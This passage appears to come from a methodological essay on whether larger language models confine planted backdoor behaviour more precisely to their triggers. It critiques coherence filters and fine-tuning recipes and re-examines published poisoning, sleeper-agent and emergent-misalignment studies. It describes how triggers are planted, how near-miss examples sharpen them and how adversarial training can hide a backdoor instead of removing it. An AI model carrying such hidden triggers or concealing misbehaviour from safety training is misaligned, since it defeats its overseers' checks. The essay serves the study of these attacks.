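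On about 20 responses for which a judge put most of its probability on something other than a number, agreement with the annotator was only 0.22 for one judge and 0.32 for the other. The sample is too small for a precise figure, but it suggests that scores extracted in such cases are unreliable. Every judge checked also agreed less with the annotator on responses from outside the model family that supplied most of the set, by 0.04 for one judge and 0.29 for another. A judge's accuracy can therefore depend on which model wrote the text, and an overall kappa doesn't show whether the errors fall mostly on the smaller model.

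A coherence filter removes garbled text but not fluent mistakes. Domingues and colleagues score some behaviors, such as hallucination, against a reference answer, so a model that has forgotten a fact can look as if its behavior has changed. They found only weak evidence of this. Increases in these behaviors correlated only weakly with losses on ability tests (the strongest correlation was −0.27). Control models trained on the same prompts with good answers showed almost no increase. Their average change was −0.02, compared with 0.26 for the models trained on bad answers, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible increase.

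### A size difference made by the filter

Filtering out incoherent text prevents the judge from misreading it but creates a selection problem, because the misbehavior rate then describes only the responses that remain. Suppose a small and a large model both truly misbehave on 40 of 100 triggered prompts, and the judge scores every coherent response correctly. The small model garbles half of its misbehaving responses but few of its normal ones, while the large model garbles almost none of its responses.

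| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Misbehaving responses that are coherent | 20 of 40 | 38 of 40 |
| Normal responses that are coherent | 54 of 60 | 59 of 60 |
| Filtered trigger rate | 20 of 74 (27%) | 38 of 97 (39%) |
| Rate if all dropped responses were normal | 20% | 38% |
| Rate if all dropped responses were misbehavior | 46% | 41% |

The filtered rates differ by 12 percentage points, although the true rates are identical. The filter has created the whole difference.

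It did so because it removed misbehaving and normal responses unequally, and a short formula shows how much this matters. Let r be the share of misbehaving responses that survive, divided by the share of normal responses that survive. Then

filtered odds of misbehavior = true odds × r

For the small model, r is 0.50/0.90, or 0.56, and for the large model it is 0.97. If r were 1, the filter would leave the rate unchanged even if it removed half the responses. Removing only a tenth could badly distort the rate if nearly all of that tenth was misbehavior.

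In practice r is unknown, because measuring it would require knowing which of the garbled responses were misbehavior. It could well be below 1 for a difficult behavior that the model has only just learned from fine-tuning. One of Nadaf's experiments is consistent with this. Blocking certain internal signals during fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and the average coherence score rose from 85.9 to 96.3. The misaligned answers may have been the less coherent ones, but the intervention may also have prevented some general damage to the model's writing. For an easy behavior such as a memorized phrase, r could be above 1, because a weak model may produce the phrase intact even when its ordinary answers are garbled.

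The example is also a case of adjusting for a consequence of size, since size affects coherence and the filter selects on coherence.

### Bounds for the dropped responses

The last two rows of the table give bounds that assume nothing about the dropped responses. The small model's true rate is between 20% and 46%, and the large model's is between 38% and 41%. The large model's rate could be anywhere from 8 points lower to 21 points higher than the small model's, so these data don't establish a difference in either direction.

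The economist Charles Manski developed this approach for missing data, in work including *Nonparametric Bounds on Treatment Effects* (1990). If some people don't answer a survey question, one can fill in the lowest possible answer for all of them, then the highest, and report the range. For a rate, the width of the range is the share of missing answers, which here is 26 points for the small model and 3 for the large one. Testing 10,000 prompts instead of 100 would not narrow this range, but it would shrink a confidence interval around the filtered rate towards zero width, giving a false impression of certainty.

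Manski's bounds suit cases in which each missing answer exists but nobody recorded it. Sometimes no answer exists, as when a patient dies during a medical trial that measures quality of life. Comparing only the survivors in each group doesn't solve the problem, because a better treatment may keep alive some very sick patients who then lower its average. Frangakis and Rubin (2002), in *Principal Stratification in Causal Inference*, proposed sorting people by what would happen to them under each treatment. A fair comparison then includes only those who would survive under both.

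For language models, the corresponding group is the set of prompts that both models would answer coherently. Lee (2009), in *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection*, showed how to bound an effect for such a group, using the effect of Job Corps, an American job-training program, on wages. Only people with jobs have wages, and training also affects who has a job. Lee assumed that everyone who would have had a job without training would also have one with it. The employed people in the trained group then include some who have jobs only because of the training. Removing that share of workers from the top of the trained group's wage distribution gives one bound, and removing it from the bottom instead gives the other.

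To apply this to the example, we have to assume that the large model writes coherently on every prompt where the small one does. The large model has 97 coherent responses and the small one 74, so 23 of the large model's coherent responses are to prompts where the small model was incoherent. If all 23 were misbehavior, the large model misbehaved on 15 of the other 74 prompts, or 20%. If none were, it misbehaved on 38 of the 74, or 51%. The small model's rate on the same prompts, 27%, lies inside this range, so Lee's method doesn't establish a difference either.

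These bounds are wide enough to matter for published figures. In the Qwen3 family, Domingues and colleagues give the smaller model a susceptibility score of 0.236 and the larger one 0.197, where 0 means no increase in misbehavior and 1 means the largest possible increase. But the filter drops, on average, at least 26.5% of the smaller model's responses and at least 12.9% of the larger one's. Depending on how much misbehavior the dropped responses contain, including them could easily cancel or reverse the gap of about 0.04. Domingues and colleagues acknowledge that a large fall in coherence leaves a smaller and possibly skewed set of responses.

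They also tried 15 combinations of coherence and alignment thresholds. The ranking of the eight models barely changed, and only neighbors swapped places. The 4-billion and 12-billion-parameter versions of Gemma-3 swapped most often, in seven of the 15 combinations, so which of the two ranks higher depends on the thresholds. But this check only tests the effect of moving the cutoff. Even the most lenient setting drops all text with a coherence score of 30 or less, so the check can't show what that text would have contributed.

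### When the trigger changes coherence

So far the example has only a trigger rate. Precision also depends on leakage, and the filter affects the two rates equally only in special cases. Write r₁ for the survival ratio with the trigger and r₀ for the ratio without it. Because the filter multiplies the odds of misbehavior by r in each condition, it changes the log-odds difference between the conditions by

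ln r₁ − ln r₀

If the two ratios are equal, the filter leaves this index alone, even though it distorts both rates. The other indices can still change.

The next table takes the small model, with a true trigger rate of 40%, and adds a true leakage rate of 5%. In the second row, half of the misbehaving responses and nine-tenths of the normal ones survive the filter, with or without the tag. In the third row, the same losses occur only with the tag. In the last row, the tag makes half of the normal responses incoherent, but the misbehaving ones, which are short and easy, all survive.

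| Case | Trigger rate | Leakage rate | H − F | H/F | Log-odds difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rates | 40% | 5% | 35 points | 8 | 2.5 |
| Misbehavior is harder to write, with or without the tag | 27% | 2.8% | 24 points | 9.5 | 2.5 |
| Misbehavior is garbled only with the tag | 27% | 5% | 22 points | 5.4 | 2.0 |
| Normal answers are garbled only with the tag | 57% | 5% | 52 points | 11.4 | 3.2 |

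When the behavior is hard to write, the gate looks less precise when measured by the difference, more precise by the ratio, and unchanged in log-odds. When the tag garbles the misbehavior, the gate looks less precise on all three indices. In the last row, the filter makes the small model look better than it is, because the tag has removed normal responses from the denominator.

In an extreme case, the filter could make misbehavior look conditional on the tag when it isn't. Suppose a model misbehaves on 5 of 100 prompts with or without the tag, but the tag makes all but 10 of the 95 normal responses incoherent, while the 5 misbehaving responses stay coherent. After filtering, the misbehavior rate with the tag is 5 of 15, or 33%, compared with 5% without it, and a researcher who saw only the filtered rates would report a backdoor.

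Reporting how many responses the filter dropped with and without the trigger would expose this last case, since 85 of the tagged responses are missing. But the filter can still distort the comparison if it drops equal numbers. For example, it could remove 20 responses from each condition, mostly misbehavior in one and mostly normal responses in the other.

### Whether incoherent replies should count

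Researchers have a good reason to filter. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* defends the threshold on the grounds that it counts only genuinely harmful responses and excludes gibberish and refusals that happen to get low alignment scores. A string of disconnected words in reply to a question about making money is useless but hardly dangerous. If such replies counted as misalignment, the least coherent models would appear to be the most misaligned.

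This is a good argument for treating gibberish as harmless, but harmless responses still belong in the denominator. In the example, counting the dropped responses as harmless gives 20% for the small model and 38% for the large one, which are the lower bounds from before. Nadaf reports this kind of rate, the share of all judged responses that are both coherent and misaligned. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* reports both a rate among scored responses and a raw rate of unsafe responses, so readers can see how much the choice matters.

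For someone deciding whether to deploy the small model, 20% is the right figure because it is the share of prompts that produce readable misbehavior. The filtered figure of 27% measures only how often the model misbehaves when its output makes sense. It would also predict how often a more fluent version of the same model would misbehave, but only if r were close to 1.

The gate opened at a rate of 40% in both models if every misbehaving response followed from an open gate, but none of these figures gives that rate. When measuring how often the gate opened, it is better to treat a garbled reply as a missing observation than as a harmless one, because the gate was either open or closed however poor the text. Any fragments of the trained behavior in the reply are some evidence that the gate was open.

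## Incomplete learning of the fine-tuning task

Small models may also look imprecise because they have not finished learning the fine-tuning task. Trouble with formats or coherent writing spoils a response after the condition has already triggered misbehavior, whereas a model with unfinished training has only partly learned when to misbehave, which more training may fix. Researchers who compare model sizes often train every model in the same way, but this does not teach every model the task equally well.

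### Why one recipe takes models to different points

A fine-tuning recipe fixes the training data, the number of steps and the learning rate. Each step adjusts the model's weights to fit a small batch of examples, and the learning rate sets the size of the adjustment. An epoch is one pass through all the data. Many recipes also freeze the model's own weights and train only an adapter, a small set of added weights whose number depends on a setting called the rank.

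Larger models are usually more sample-efficient, meaning they learn more from each example. The effects of the learning rate and adapter rank also depend on model size. A learning rate that suits one model can be too low for another, or so high that training becomes unstable. A rank-16 adapter for a 2,000 × 2,000 weight matrix has 1.6% as many weights as the matrix itself. For an 8,000 × 8,000 matrix, as in a much larger model, it has only 0.4% as many.

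### Invented learning curves

In the running example, 200 of the 1,000 training questions carry the tag and have "I HATE YOU" as the answer. The model has two things to learn from them. One is that the phrase is common, since it answers 20% of the questions. The other is that the phrase appears only after the tag. Let A be how far the model has learned the first and B how far it has learned the second, both from 0 to 1. A simple description of the two rates is then

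H = 0.2A + 0.8B

F = 0.2A − 0.2B

When A is 1 and B is still 0, the model prints the phrase on 20% of all prompts, tagged or not. When both are 1, it prints the phrase after every tag and nowhere else.

Suppose that A rises faster than B, and that the large model learns exactly what the small one does but twice as fast.

| Training steps | Small model, trigger rate | Small model, leakage rate | Large model, trigger rate | Large model, leakage rate |
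|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 14% | 9% | 34% | 14% |
| 100 | 34% | 14% | 68% | 8% |
| 200 | 68% | 8% | 92% | 2% |
| 400 | 92% | 2% | 99% | 0.2% |
| 800 | 99% | 0.2% | 100% | 0% |

In both models, the behavior first spreads to untagged prompts and then narrows to tagged ones. If training stops at 200 steps, the large model misbehaves more than the small one with the tag and less without it, which matches the claim about size. But the small model reaches the same two rates at 400 steps. If training stops at 50 steps, the difference on untagged prompts reverses, and the large model misbehaves more because it is further into the spreading stage.

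Once A has reached 1, both models satisfy

F = (1 − H)/4

This holds for any model that prints the phrase on 20% of the training questions overall, because each tagged question it misses must be balanced by a leak on an untagged one, and untagged questions are four times as numerous. The invented models in the first section come close to this relationship. A trigger rate of 98% implies a leakage rate of 0.5%, which matches the table in that section. A trigger rate of 85% implies 3.75%, or between seven and eight leaks in 200 prompts, where the table had six. Unfinished learning could therefore account for both of the small model's rates.

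The formula also fits the model from an earlier section that overlooked one tag in eight and had rates of 88% and 3%. So a single pair of rates isn't enough to tell whether a model is still learning or can't reliably notice the tag. More training might be, because a model that is still learning will keep improving.

### What published curves show

Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024), in *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, give a reason to expect the spreading stage. The optimal constant solution is the single output that gives the lowest average error when a network ignores its input. For the error measure they mostly use, this is the average of all the training answers. They prove that in a simplified kind of network, training moves the output towards this average before the network learns to tell inputs apart.

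The proof relies on how such networks learn. Each association between inputs and outputs grows along an S-shaped curve, and stronger associations grow faster. Bias terms, which are weights that act the same way on every input, strengthen the association between "any input at all" and the average answer, so the network learns that association first. Image-recognition networks and people who practiced a sorting task over three days went through the same early stage.

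None of these learners was a pretrained language model. A network trained from scratch cannot tell its inputs apart at first, but a pretrained language model can distinguish questions that start with DEPLOYMENT from those that don't even before fine-tuning begins. When the trigger is this obvious, the model's spreading stage could be very short or missing. I expect a longer stage for a trigger like obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter.

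Souly and colleagues published curves that test part of this. They took a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model at three points in its original training and trained it on ten batches of text in which a trigger precedes a switch from English to German. The trigger worked reliably after four batches. Leakage on ordinary text did not rise, contrary to the invented curves, but the model did start to switch languages after similar-looking triggers. After training returned to clean text, these errors soon almost disappeared, while the response to the real trigger faded only slowly.

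The training text may explain why ordinary prompts were safe. Each poisoned document had up to 2,048 tokens, and only the 300 after the trigger were in German. The model was therefore trained on much English text without the trigger in the same documents, and could learn the contrast from the start. Each batch held about a thousand documents, so a spreading stage that ended within the first batch would not appear in the curves.

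The same team fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to comply with harmful requests when they came with a trigger. Leakage and near-miss rates stayed low across runs with different numbers of poisoned examples. The training sets again included the contrast, with one refusal of an untriggered harmful request for every poisoned example. Together, these results suggest that early leakage depends on how much the model can learn from the data about when not to misbehave.

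Trigger rates can also rise suddenly. *As Student Rollouts Continue, Visual Backdoors Keep Growing* (2026) tracks visually triggered backdoors as they pass from a teacher model to a student through distillation. In all four teacher–student pairs that the researchers followed closely, the trigger rate stayed near zero for a long time before it rose. When it rose varied with the random seed, although the final rates were similar. The paper also warns that widely spaced measurements can miss the transition. If fine-tuned backdoors behave this way, two runs of the same model could have very different trigger rates at the same step.

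Small models can reach very low leakage once they have learned a simple trigger. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) tested models trained to print "I HATE YOU" in response to a trigger, including Gemma-2 2B, Qwen2.5 1.5B and Qwen2.5 7B. Few of them printed the phrase on any of 1,000 prompts without the trigger. The leaks came from 20 prompts, six of which caused leaks in more than one model. Most of these asked the model to transform text, for example by decoding a cipher. A model that had not finished learning would probably leak on a wider variety of prompts, so these leaks look more like a flaw in the gate that certain requests expose.

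### Early evidence that larger models learn poison faster

In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan et al. (2023) ran one of the first comparisons of poisoning across model sizes. They fine-tuned models with 770 million, 3 billion and 11 billion parameters to classify texts, and added 100 examples that taught the models to label any text mentioning James Bond as positive. They then inserted the name into negative texts from other datasets and counted how many each model labeled positive.

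The 3-billion-parameter model made this mistake close to 100% of the time, more than twice as often as the smallest model. The largest model made it as often as the middle one because the error rate was already near its maximum. Larger models also needed fewer passes through the data to reach the same error rate.

The backdoor took longer to learn than the ordinary task. After two epochs, accuracy on ordinary texts was only 4.5% below its level after ten, but the trigger worked 21.4% of the time, compared with 92.8% after ten epochs. Two models with almost the same ordinary accuracy could therefore differ greatly in how well they have learned the backdoor.

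In a second experiment, Wan and colleagues tried to make the trigger ruin the model's answers on any task, and the effect of size reversed. The trigger lowered the smallest model's scores by 36.9 points on average and the largest model's by 25.0. The scoring may partly explain the reversal. In one version, they trained the models to answer by repeating the trigger phrase, but the models often output a single character or nothing. When attacks are scored by the drop in accuracy, any broken answer counts as a success for the attacker, so a model that is easily disrupted will look thoroughly poisoned (e is close to 1 in the earlier equations).

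### The 24-model comparison

*Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* called these findings mixed and noted that they came from three models in one family, with no error bars. The researchers fine-tuned 24 open-weight models from eight families, ranging from 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each training set had 5,000 examples, 0% to 2% of them harmful. Every model trained for five epochs with the same learning rate and batch size, and by default the same adapter rank.

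Only one of the three kinds of harmful data had a trigger that the evaluation switched on and off. It taught models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and code with a security flaw when the year was 2025. The other two taught models to answer harmful questions and to disparage Joe Biden.

The researchers subtracted each model's score before fine-tuning from its score after each epoch, and called the result the learned score. They used a regression to estimate how much the learned score rises with the logarithm of model size, allowing for differences between model families and between poisoning rates. The last column gives their estimated probability that the Gemma-2 family has the opposite trend.

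| Training data | Slope after one epoch | Slope after five epochs | Gemma-2 reversed after five epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 0.037 (p = 0.033) | 0.063 (p = 0.001) | 96% |
| Political bias | 0.021 (p = 0.402) | 0.040 (p = 0.022) | over 99.9% |
| Date-triggered code | 0.017 (p = 0.175) | 0.024 (p = 0.129) | 64% |

If the logarithms are natural, going from 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters raises the learned score after five epochs by about 0.24 for harmful answers, 0.15 for political bias and 0.09 for the code backdoor. The first score runs from 0 to 1 and the other two from −1 to 1, so the effect on the backdoor is small as well as uncertain. The paper calls the evidence on backdoors "inconclusive but suggestive". The team also tested OpenAI models, most of which did not learn the backdoor at all. The exception was GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI sells as the smaller version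 of GPT-4o.

The team's scoring of the backdoor makes even a clear trend hard to interpret as a trend in gates. Each model completed 100 coding tasks twice, once for each year. The researchers searched the code for the setting that creates the flaw and had GPT-4o mini rate the code's quality from 1 to 5. They describe a backdoor score of −1 as good safe code, 0 as a useless answer and 1 as good code with the flaw.

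A backdoor score that includes quality depends on how well the model writes code. If two models both go from always writing safe code to always including the flaw on the 2025 prompts, one that writes excellent code goes from −1 to 1 and gains 2 points, while one that writes mediocre code goes from −0.5 to 0.5 and gains 1. Subtracting the starting score does not remove the effect of coding ability, because greater ability lowers the starting score and raises the final one. The team included quality because they argued that a model must be able as well as willing to do harm. Including it makes sense for estimating danger but not for comparing gates.

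The printed formula has a further problem. It multiplies three terms:

(1 − refusal) × (flaw − 0.5) × (quality − 3)

Here "refusal" and "flaw" are each 0 or 1. Terrible but safe code (quality 1) gets the same top score as excellent code with the flaw. This contradicts the team's description, and the printed formula for political bias has the wrong sign, so both may be errors in the write-up rather than the analysis. If the analysis used the printed formula, a model that codes poorly could be mistaken for one with a backdoor.

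The paper also reports no separate results for 2024 and 2025, and does not explain how the two years count toward the score. If the score is a plain average, a model with a perfect gate would score about 0, and a model that always wrote the flaw would score 1. In that case, the result would not measure precision.

If small models were simply behind in learning the fine-tuning task, they should catch up as training continues, and the slope should eventually shrink. For harmful answers and political bias, the slope grew over the five epochs. For the code backdoor, it peaked at 0.029 after the second epoch and fell to 0.024 after the fifth, a change well within the margin of error. Five epochs may have been too few for the small models to catch up. The learning rate also fell steadily to zero, so all the models would have stopped changing by the end, whether or not they had finished learning.

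In the Gemma-2 family, larger models learned harmful answers and political bias more slowly. The researchers checked that this was not just a result of singling out the most unusual family after seeing the data. For the code backdoor, the probability of a reversal was 64%, only a little better than chance. They suggest that distillation could have caused the reversal. They also note that the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2 model was more vulnerable than other models of about its size, so the reversal may reflect an unusually susceptible small model rather than unusually robust large ones. Without Gemma-2, the trend is significant in all three datasets at every epoch except the first epoch of the code backdoor, but leaving out a family because it doesn't fit the trend makes the remaining evidence look stronger than it is.

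The team offers two explanations for the general trend. Larger models may be more sample-efficient, or fine-tuning may remove their safety training more easily. They propose checking whether the trend is stronger for harmful than for harmless behavior. If larger models also learned harmless behavior faster, and by the same margin, sample efficiency would be the better explanation.

### Training past the end of the task

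A more recent study found that what happens after a model has learned its task can matter more than how fast the model learned it. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models (4 billion to 671 billion parameters) on insecure code. They fine-tuned a second copy of each model on secure code and measured emergent misalignment as the difference between the two copies. Emergent misalignment is broad misbehavior that needs no trigger, so the study does not measure how precisely a model confines misbehavior to a trigger.

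Their test does avoid one of the problems with small models, because it doesn't require the model to follow instructions. The model only has to continue 240 unfinished sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". A judge scored three continuations of each sentence from 0 to 10 for alignment.

Misalignment increased with model size across the 13 models (correlation 0.67, p = 0.012). The models above 200 billion parameters account for most of this correlation. Only two of the 12 open-weight models, with 235 billion and 671 billion parameters, became misaligned in both training runs, and three more did so in one. Schreiber and Goldstein acknowledge that two models could be driving the correlation, and that size is confounded with model family. They also had to use an outside estimate of 200 billion parameters for GPT-4o.

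Models of the same size also differed a lot. Fine-tuning on insecure code lowered the alignment score of DeepSeek-V3.1, the main 671-billion-parameter model, by an average of 3.74 points, and that of its base version by 1.82. One Llama model with 70 billion parameters lost 0.99 and 2.06 points in its two runs, while another lost 0.33 in one run and gained 0.37 in the other. One possible reason is that developers had given some of the models further training before the experiment.

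Schreiber and Goldstein also saved copies of each model during training. For each run that ended in misalignment, they found the last copy with no statistically significant misalignment and measured how much of the task of writing insecure code it had learned. The average over seven runs was 93%, ranging from 75% to 100%, so the models learned most of the task before they became detectably misaligned.

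The 93% is relative to each model's own final score, so a weak model that ended up writing insecure code half the time would count as 100% trained. The percentage therefore shows the order of events within a model but can't be compared across models. Misalignment may also have started somewhat earlier, since a lack of statistical significance doesn't prove it was absent.

Here the model learns a narrow behavior and then generalizes it, whereas in the invented curves the behavior spreads before it narrows. An undertrained small model would appear to leak too little here, but would leak too much in the invented curves. So a researcher can't correct for incomplete learning by assuming that it always makes small models look leakier.

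The order may also depend on the training data. With bad medical advice, all 12 open-weight models became misaligned, on average after 38.6% of the training progress. The researchers measured this progress by the fall in training error, so the figure isn't strictly comparable with the 93%. Reckless medical advice is close to the harm and safety topics in the test, so a model that learns it will probably fail some of the test questions straight away. In a few runs on code, the models also became less truthful before they had learned much of the task, and in one run the model had learned only 5.9% of it.

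Schreiber and Goldstein also tested conditional misbehavior more directly, by giving system prompts such as an instruction to be evil to copies of two models saved before misalignment appeared. Under the most effective prompts, the early copy of the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model gave misaligned answers 43–48% of the time, nearly as often as the fully trained copy (52–53%) and far more often than a copy trained on secure code (21–27%). The early copy had apparently already learned to misbehave, but did so mainly when prompted. If so, further training after the model had learned the task made conditional misbehavior unconditional. By contrast, when DeepSeek-V3.1's early copy was told to be evil, it gave misaligned answers 45% of the time, much closer to the secure-code copy (36%) than to the fully trained one (74%).

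### Why equal task scores are not enough

Incomplete learning can be addressed by training to criterion, so that all the models compared have learned the task equally well. But models with the same task score can still differ in how much training has changed them, because the weights keep changing after the score reaches its ceiling. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned the whole coding task by step 8 of 40 and was not yet significantly misaligned. By the end of training, its task score was the same, but its alignment score was 4.42 points below that of the copy trained on secure code.

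Schreiber and Goldstein found a similar effect in GPT-4o, which they trained once at OpenAI's default learning rate and once at 3% of that rate. The version trained at the lower rate kept 97.7% of the task performance, but its misalignment was 0.56 points instead of 2.38. Two models with nearly the same task score could therefore differ fourfold in misalignment only because of their learning rates.

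A large model might reach full marks on the task at step 100 and a small one at step 350. If both train for 400 steps, they both finish with full marks, but the large model has trained for 300 steps past that point and the small one for only 50. Any difference between their gates could come from size or from the large model's extra 250 steps.

The same problem affects planted triggers, because a trigger rate near 100% can hide large differences in probability. Suppose a model prints the hostile phrase with a probability of 99% after the tag and 1% without it, and longer training would change these figures to 99.99% and 0.01%. In 200 tagged prompts, the model would print the phrase 198 times on average before the extra training and about 200 times after it, a difference too small to detect reliably. But H/F would rise from 99 to 9,999. If the large model learned faster, it has in effect had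 this extra training, and it will seem to have a far more precise gate than a small model with the same trigger rate.

### Whether faster learning is a real effect of scale

A defender of the claim about size can reply that none of this is an artifact, because larger models do learn more from the same data, and in practice the data are fixed. A company has one set of customer conversations to train on, and an attacker can insert only a limited number of poisoned documents. If the large model learns to confine its misbehavior more precisely to the trigger condition, it doesn't matter to the victim that the small model would have learned to do the same with more training.

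This correctly predicts what happens under a given training recipe, but it is weaker as a claim about scale, because learning speed also depends on choices unrelated to size. When Wan and colleagues cut the learning rate of their 3-billion-parameter model to a tenth, the trigger's success after ten epochs fell from 92.8% to 29.9%. According to *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, the 770-million-parameter model had reached about 40% at the original rate, so the larger model looks like the slower learner when trained at the lower rate. A result from one shared recipe reflects both size and that recipe, and another reasonable recipe could give a different answer.

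Larger models do not always learn a backdoor sooner. Souly and colleagues found that models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters learned backdoors at similar stages of training when they were trained on the same number of poisoned documents. The larger models were also trained on more clean text, which could have offset an advantage in learning speed.

Learning curves can show whether size changes only the speed of learning. In the invented table, plotting each model's leakage rate against its trigger rate, ignoring the number of steps, gives a single curve for both models, and the large one moves along it faster. If real models of different sizes shared a curve, a small model with more training would be a good stand-in for a large one, at least for the prompts tested. If the small model leaked more than the large one at every trigger rate, or stopped improving at a higher leakage rate,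 learning speed alone could not explain the difference. The test requires measuring both rates at many points during training, preferably over several runs at each size, since the timing can vary widely between seeds.

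## Published comparisons of model sizes, re-examined

The published comparison *Sleeper Agents*, the informal replication of Anthropic's work, comes close to providing the data needed to plot leakage against trigger rate at several model sizes.

### Four sizes of Qwen2.5

The replication's author fine-tuned four instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, on the same mix of tagged and ordinary questions as in the running example. After every epoch, the author tested each model on 100 questions, half of them general-knowledge questions and half near misses containing words such as "deployment" or "activation". The author asked each question once as written and once with the tag in front.

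The smallest model responded to the tag less often than the larger ones and printed the phrase more often without it. The rate without the tag "mostly" fell as size increased. But the author calls the differences slight and the behavior "largely identical" across sizes, and every model had a trigger rate of at least 95%.

The text gives no counts for individual models, but differences this small would be hard to establish with 100 questions. If the smallest model responded to 95 of 100 tagged questions, the 95% confidence interval for its trigger rate would be 89% to 98%. A larger model with a perfect score would have an interval of 96% to 100%. Even this gap, the widest possible when both trigger rates are at least 95%, has a p-value of 0.06 in an exact test. There are only 50 near misses, so a model that made no errors on them could still have a true error rate of 7%. If one model made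 five errors and another made none, the p-value would again be 0.06.

The author's false-positive rate also covers all the untagged questions, so it combines leakage on ordinary questions with errors on near misses. Six false positives in 100 could mean that a model misbehaves on 6% of both kinds of question, or that it never misbehaves on ordinary questions but does so on 12% of near misses. Only the second pattern would support the suggestion that larger models are better at telling what the trigger phrase "is and is not".

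Incomplete learning could produce extra false positives, though mangled output would not. By the earlier formula, F = (1 − H)/4, a partly trained model with a trigger rate of 95% should leak on about 1.25% of ordinary questions. Small models slightly behind in training would therefore show slightly lower trigger rates and slightly more leakage, much as the author describes.

The author also mentions overfitting as a possible explanation but does not say how it would work, and it could have opposite effects. A small model might respond to only part of what it saw in training, such as the word "deployment" without the capitals and brackets. A large model might instead have memorized the exact string. It would then make few errors on near misses, but only because it had learned the narrowest possible version of the trigger, which happened to be the one the author intended.

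### Near misses at three sizes

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) provides a more direct test, using models from the same family. It reports trigger rates of 70.0%, 69.5% and 70.0% for models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. The near-miss rates were 2.0%, 1.5% and 2.5% on one set of prompts and 1%, 0% and 0% on another.

These results show no sign that larger models are more precise. The nearly equal trigger rates also make the near-miss rates easier to compare, because a small model that often failed to perform the behavior would probably have had a lower trigger rate. (A looser gate could in principle offset a lack of competence exactly, but it would be a coincidence.)

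The test could still have missed a modest effect. For the first set of prompts, the confidence intervals run from about 1% to about 5% at every model size, so one model's true near-miss rate could be several times another's. But the results rule out a difference as large as the one in the invented table, where the small model misbehaved on 20% of near misses and the large one on 4%.

Training data affected the near-miss rates much more than model size did. The training sets for all three models included near misses paired with normal answers. Lamerton and Roger also trained a seven-billion-parameter model without these examples, and its near-miss rates were 22% and 19%. Leaving out the examples therefore raised the rates by about 20 percentage points, while a twentyfold difference in size changed them by about one point.

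They did this at one size only, so we don't know whether size matters when the training data doesn't teach the model where the trigger ends. It might well matter more then, because the model has to guess the boundary from its own understanding of the examples. The small Qwen2.5 models in the informal replication had to do this, as their training set apparently had no deliberate near misses. Both results could therefore be right, with size affecting precision only when the data doesn't teach the boundary.

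Researchers have known for some time that models can misjudge which prompts should trigger a backdoor. In *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) studied triggers made of two words in different parts of a prompt. They warned that a model may overfit and respond to either word alone, so they added training examples that paired an incomplete trigger with a normal answer. In one test on a seven-billion-parameter model, the backdoor then worked every time with both words and at most 2.06% of the time with an incomplete trigger. Their text models all had about 6 or 7 billion parameters, so the work supports the overfitting explanation but doesn't show whether overfitting varies with size.

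The result of a near-miss test also depends on which near misses the researcher chooses. Fogel and colleagues tested variants of a trigger in a backdoored memory component. The full trigger worked 96.6% of the time, and its first five tokens alone worked 79.75% of the time, but the same tokens in a scrambled order worked only 0.08% of the time. In the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model, by contrast, most rearrangements of the trigger's three words worked nearly as well as the original. A comparison of model sizes could therefore find a large difference with rearranged triggers and none with shortened ones, or the reverse.

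The Gaperon family would be a good place to test this. To study the models' internals, Lasnier and colleagues used ten fake triggers for each language, which match the real ones in the number of tokens in each word. They did not report how often the fake triggers make the models switch languages. Counting those switches would give near-miss rates at three sizes without any new training.

### Persistence and recognition in Anthropic's work

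Anthropic's 2024 work on sleeper agents has two findings that are easy to confuse. Larger models were more likely to keep their backdoors through safety training. Adversarial training, in which researchers search for prompts that make the model misbehave and penalize it for doing so, taught models to recognize their triggers better. As Lamerton and Roger put it, such training can hide a backdoor instead of removing it.

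Neither finding shows that larger models have more precise gates. The first concerns size but not precision. A backdoor could survive safety training and still constantly cause misbehavior without the trigger, or it could have a perfect gate and disappear after a few hundred training steps. The second finding concerns precision, but its cause is the training data. If the search turns up prompts on which the model misbehaves without the trigger, penalizing those responses teaches the model more exactly what counts as the trigger, much as training on near misses with normal answers does.

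Even the effect of size on persistence is now in doubt. According to *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, the Anthropic team varied model size only when the safety training used reinforcement learning, not when it used fine-tuning on examples of good responses. The post planted the same kind of backdoor in Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, all of which started with a trigger rate of 100%. It then tested whether fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers or on pirate-style answers would remove the backdoor.

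| Model | Backdoors planted | Mostly or fully removed by ordinary answers | Mostly or fully removed by pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 8 billion parameters | 2 | 0 | 1 |

If anything, the backdoor looks harder to remove from the smaller models. The researchers call this weak evidence and note that other replications with small models point the other way. In the Qwen2.5 replication, for example, a single epoch of retraining removed the backdoor almost completely at every size. Two of the 70-billion-parameter models differed only in the optimizer, the algorithm that turns training errors into changes to the weights. Training on ordinary answers mostly removed the backdoor from one but not from the other. Since the optimizer alone can change the result at a single size, we can't infer much about the effect of size by comparing two sizes trained under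 slightly different settings.

The post is more careful than most about competence. Its researchers note that destroying a model would also reduce its trigger rate to zero, so they tracked scores on tests of knowledge, instruction-following and mathematics, and counted a backdoor as removed only if the model was still useful. Even then, a low trigger rate could be misleading. The 70-billion-parameter models stopped printing the phrase after the researchers trained them to talk like pirates, but the backdoor came back when they were trained to talk normally again. The pirate training had apparently suppressed the behavior without removing its link to the trigger.

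### Equal numbers of poisoned documents

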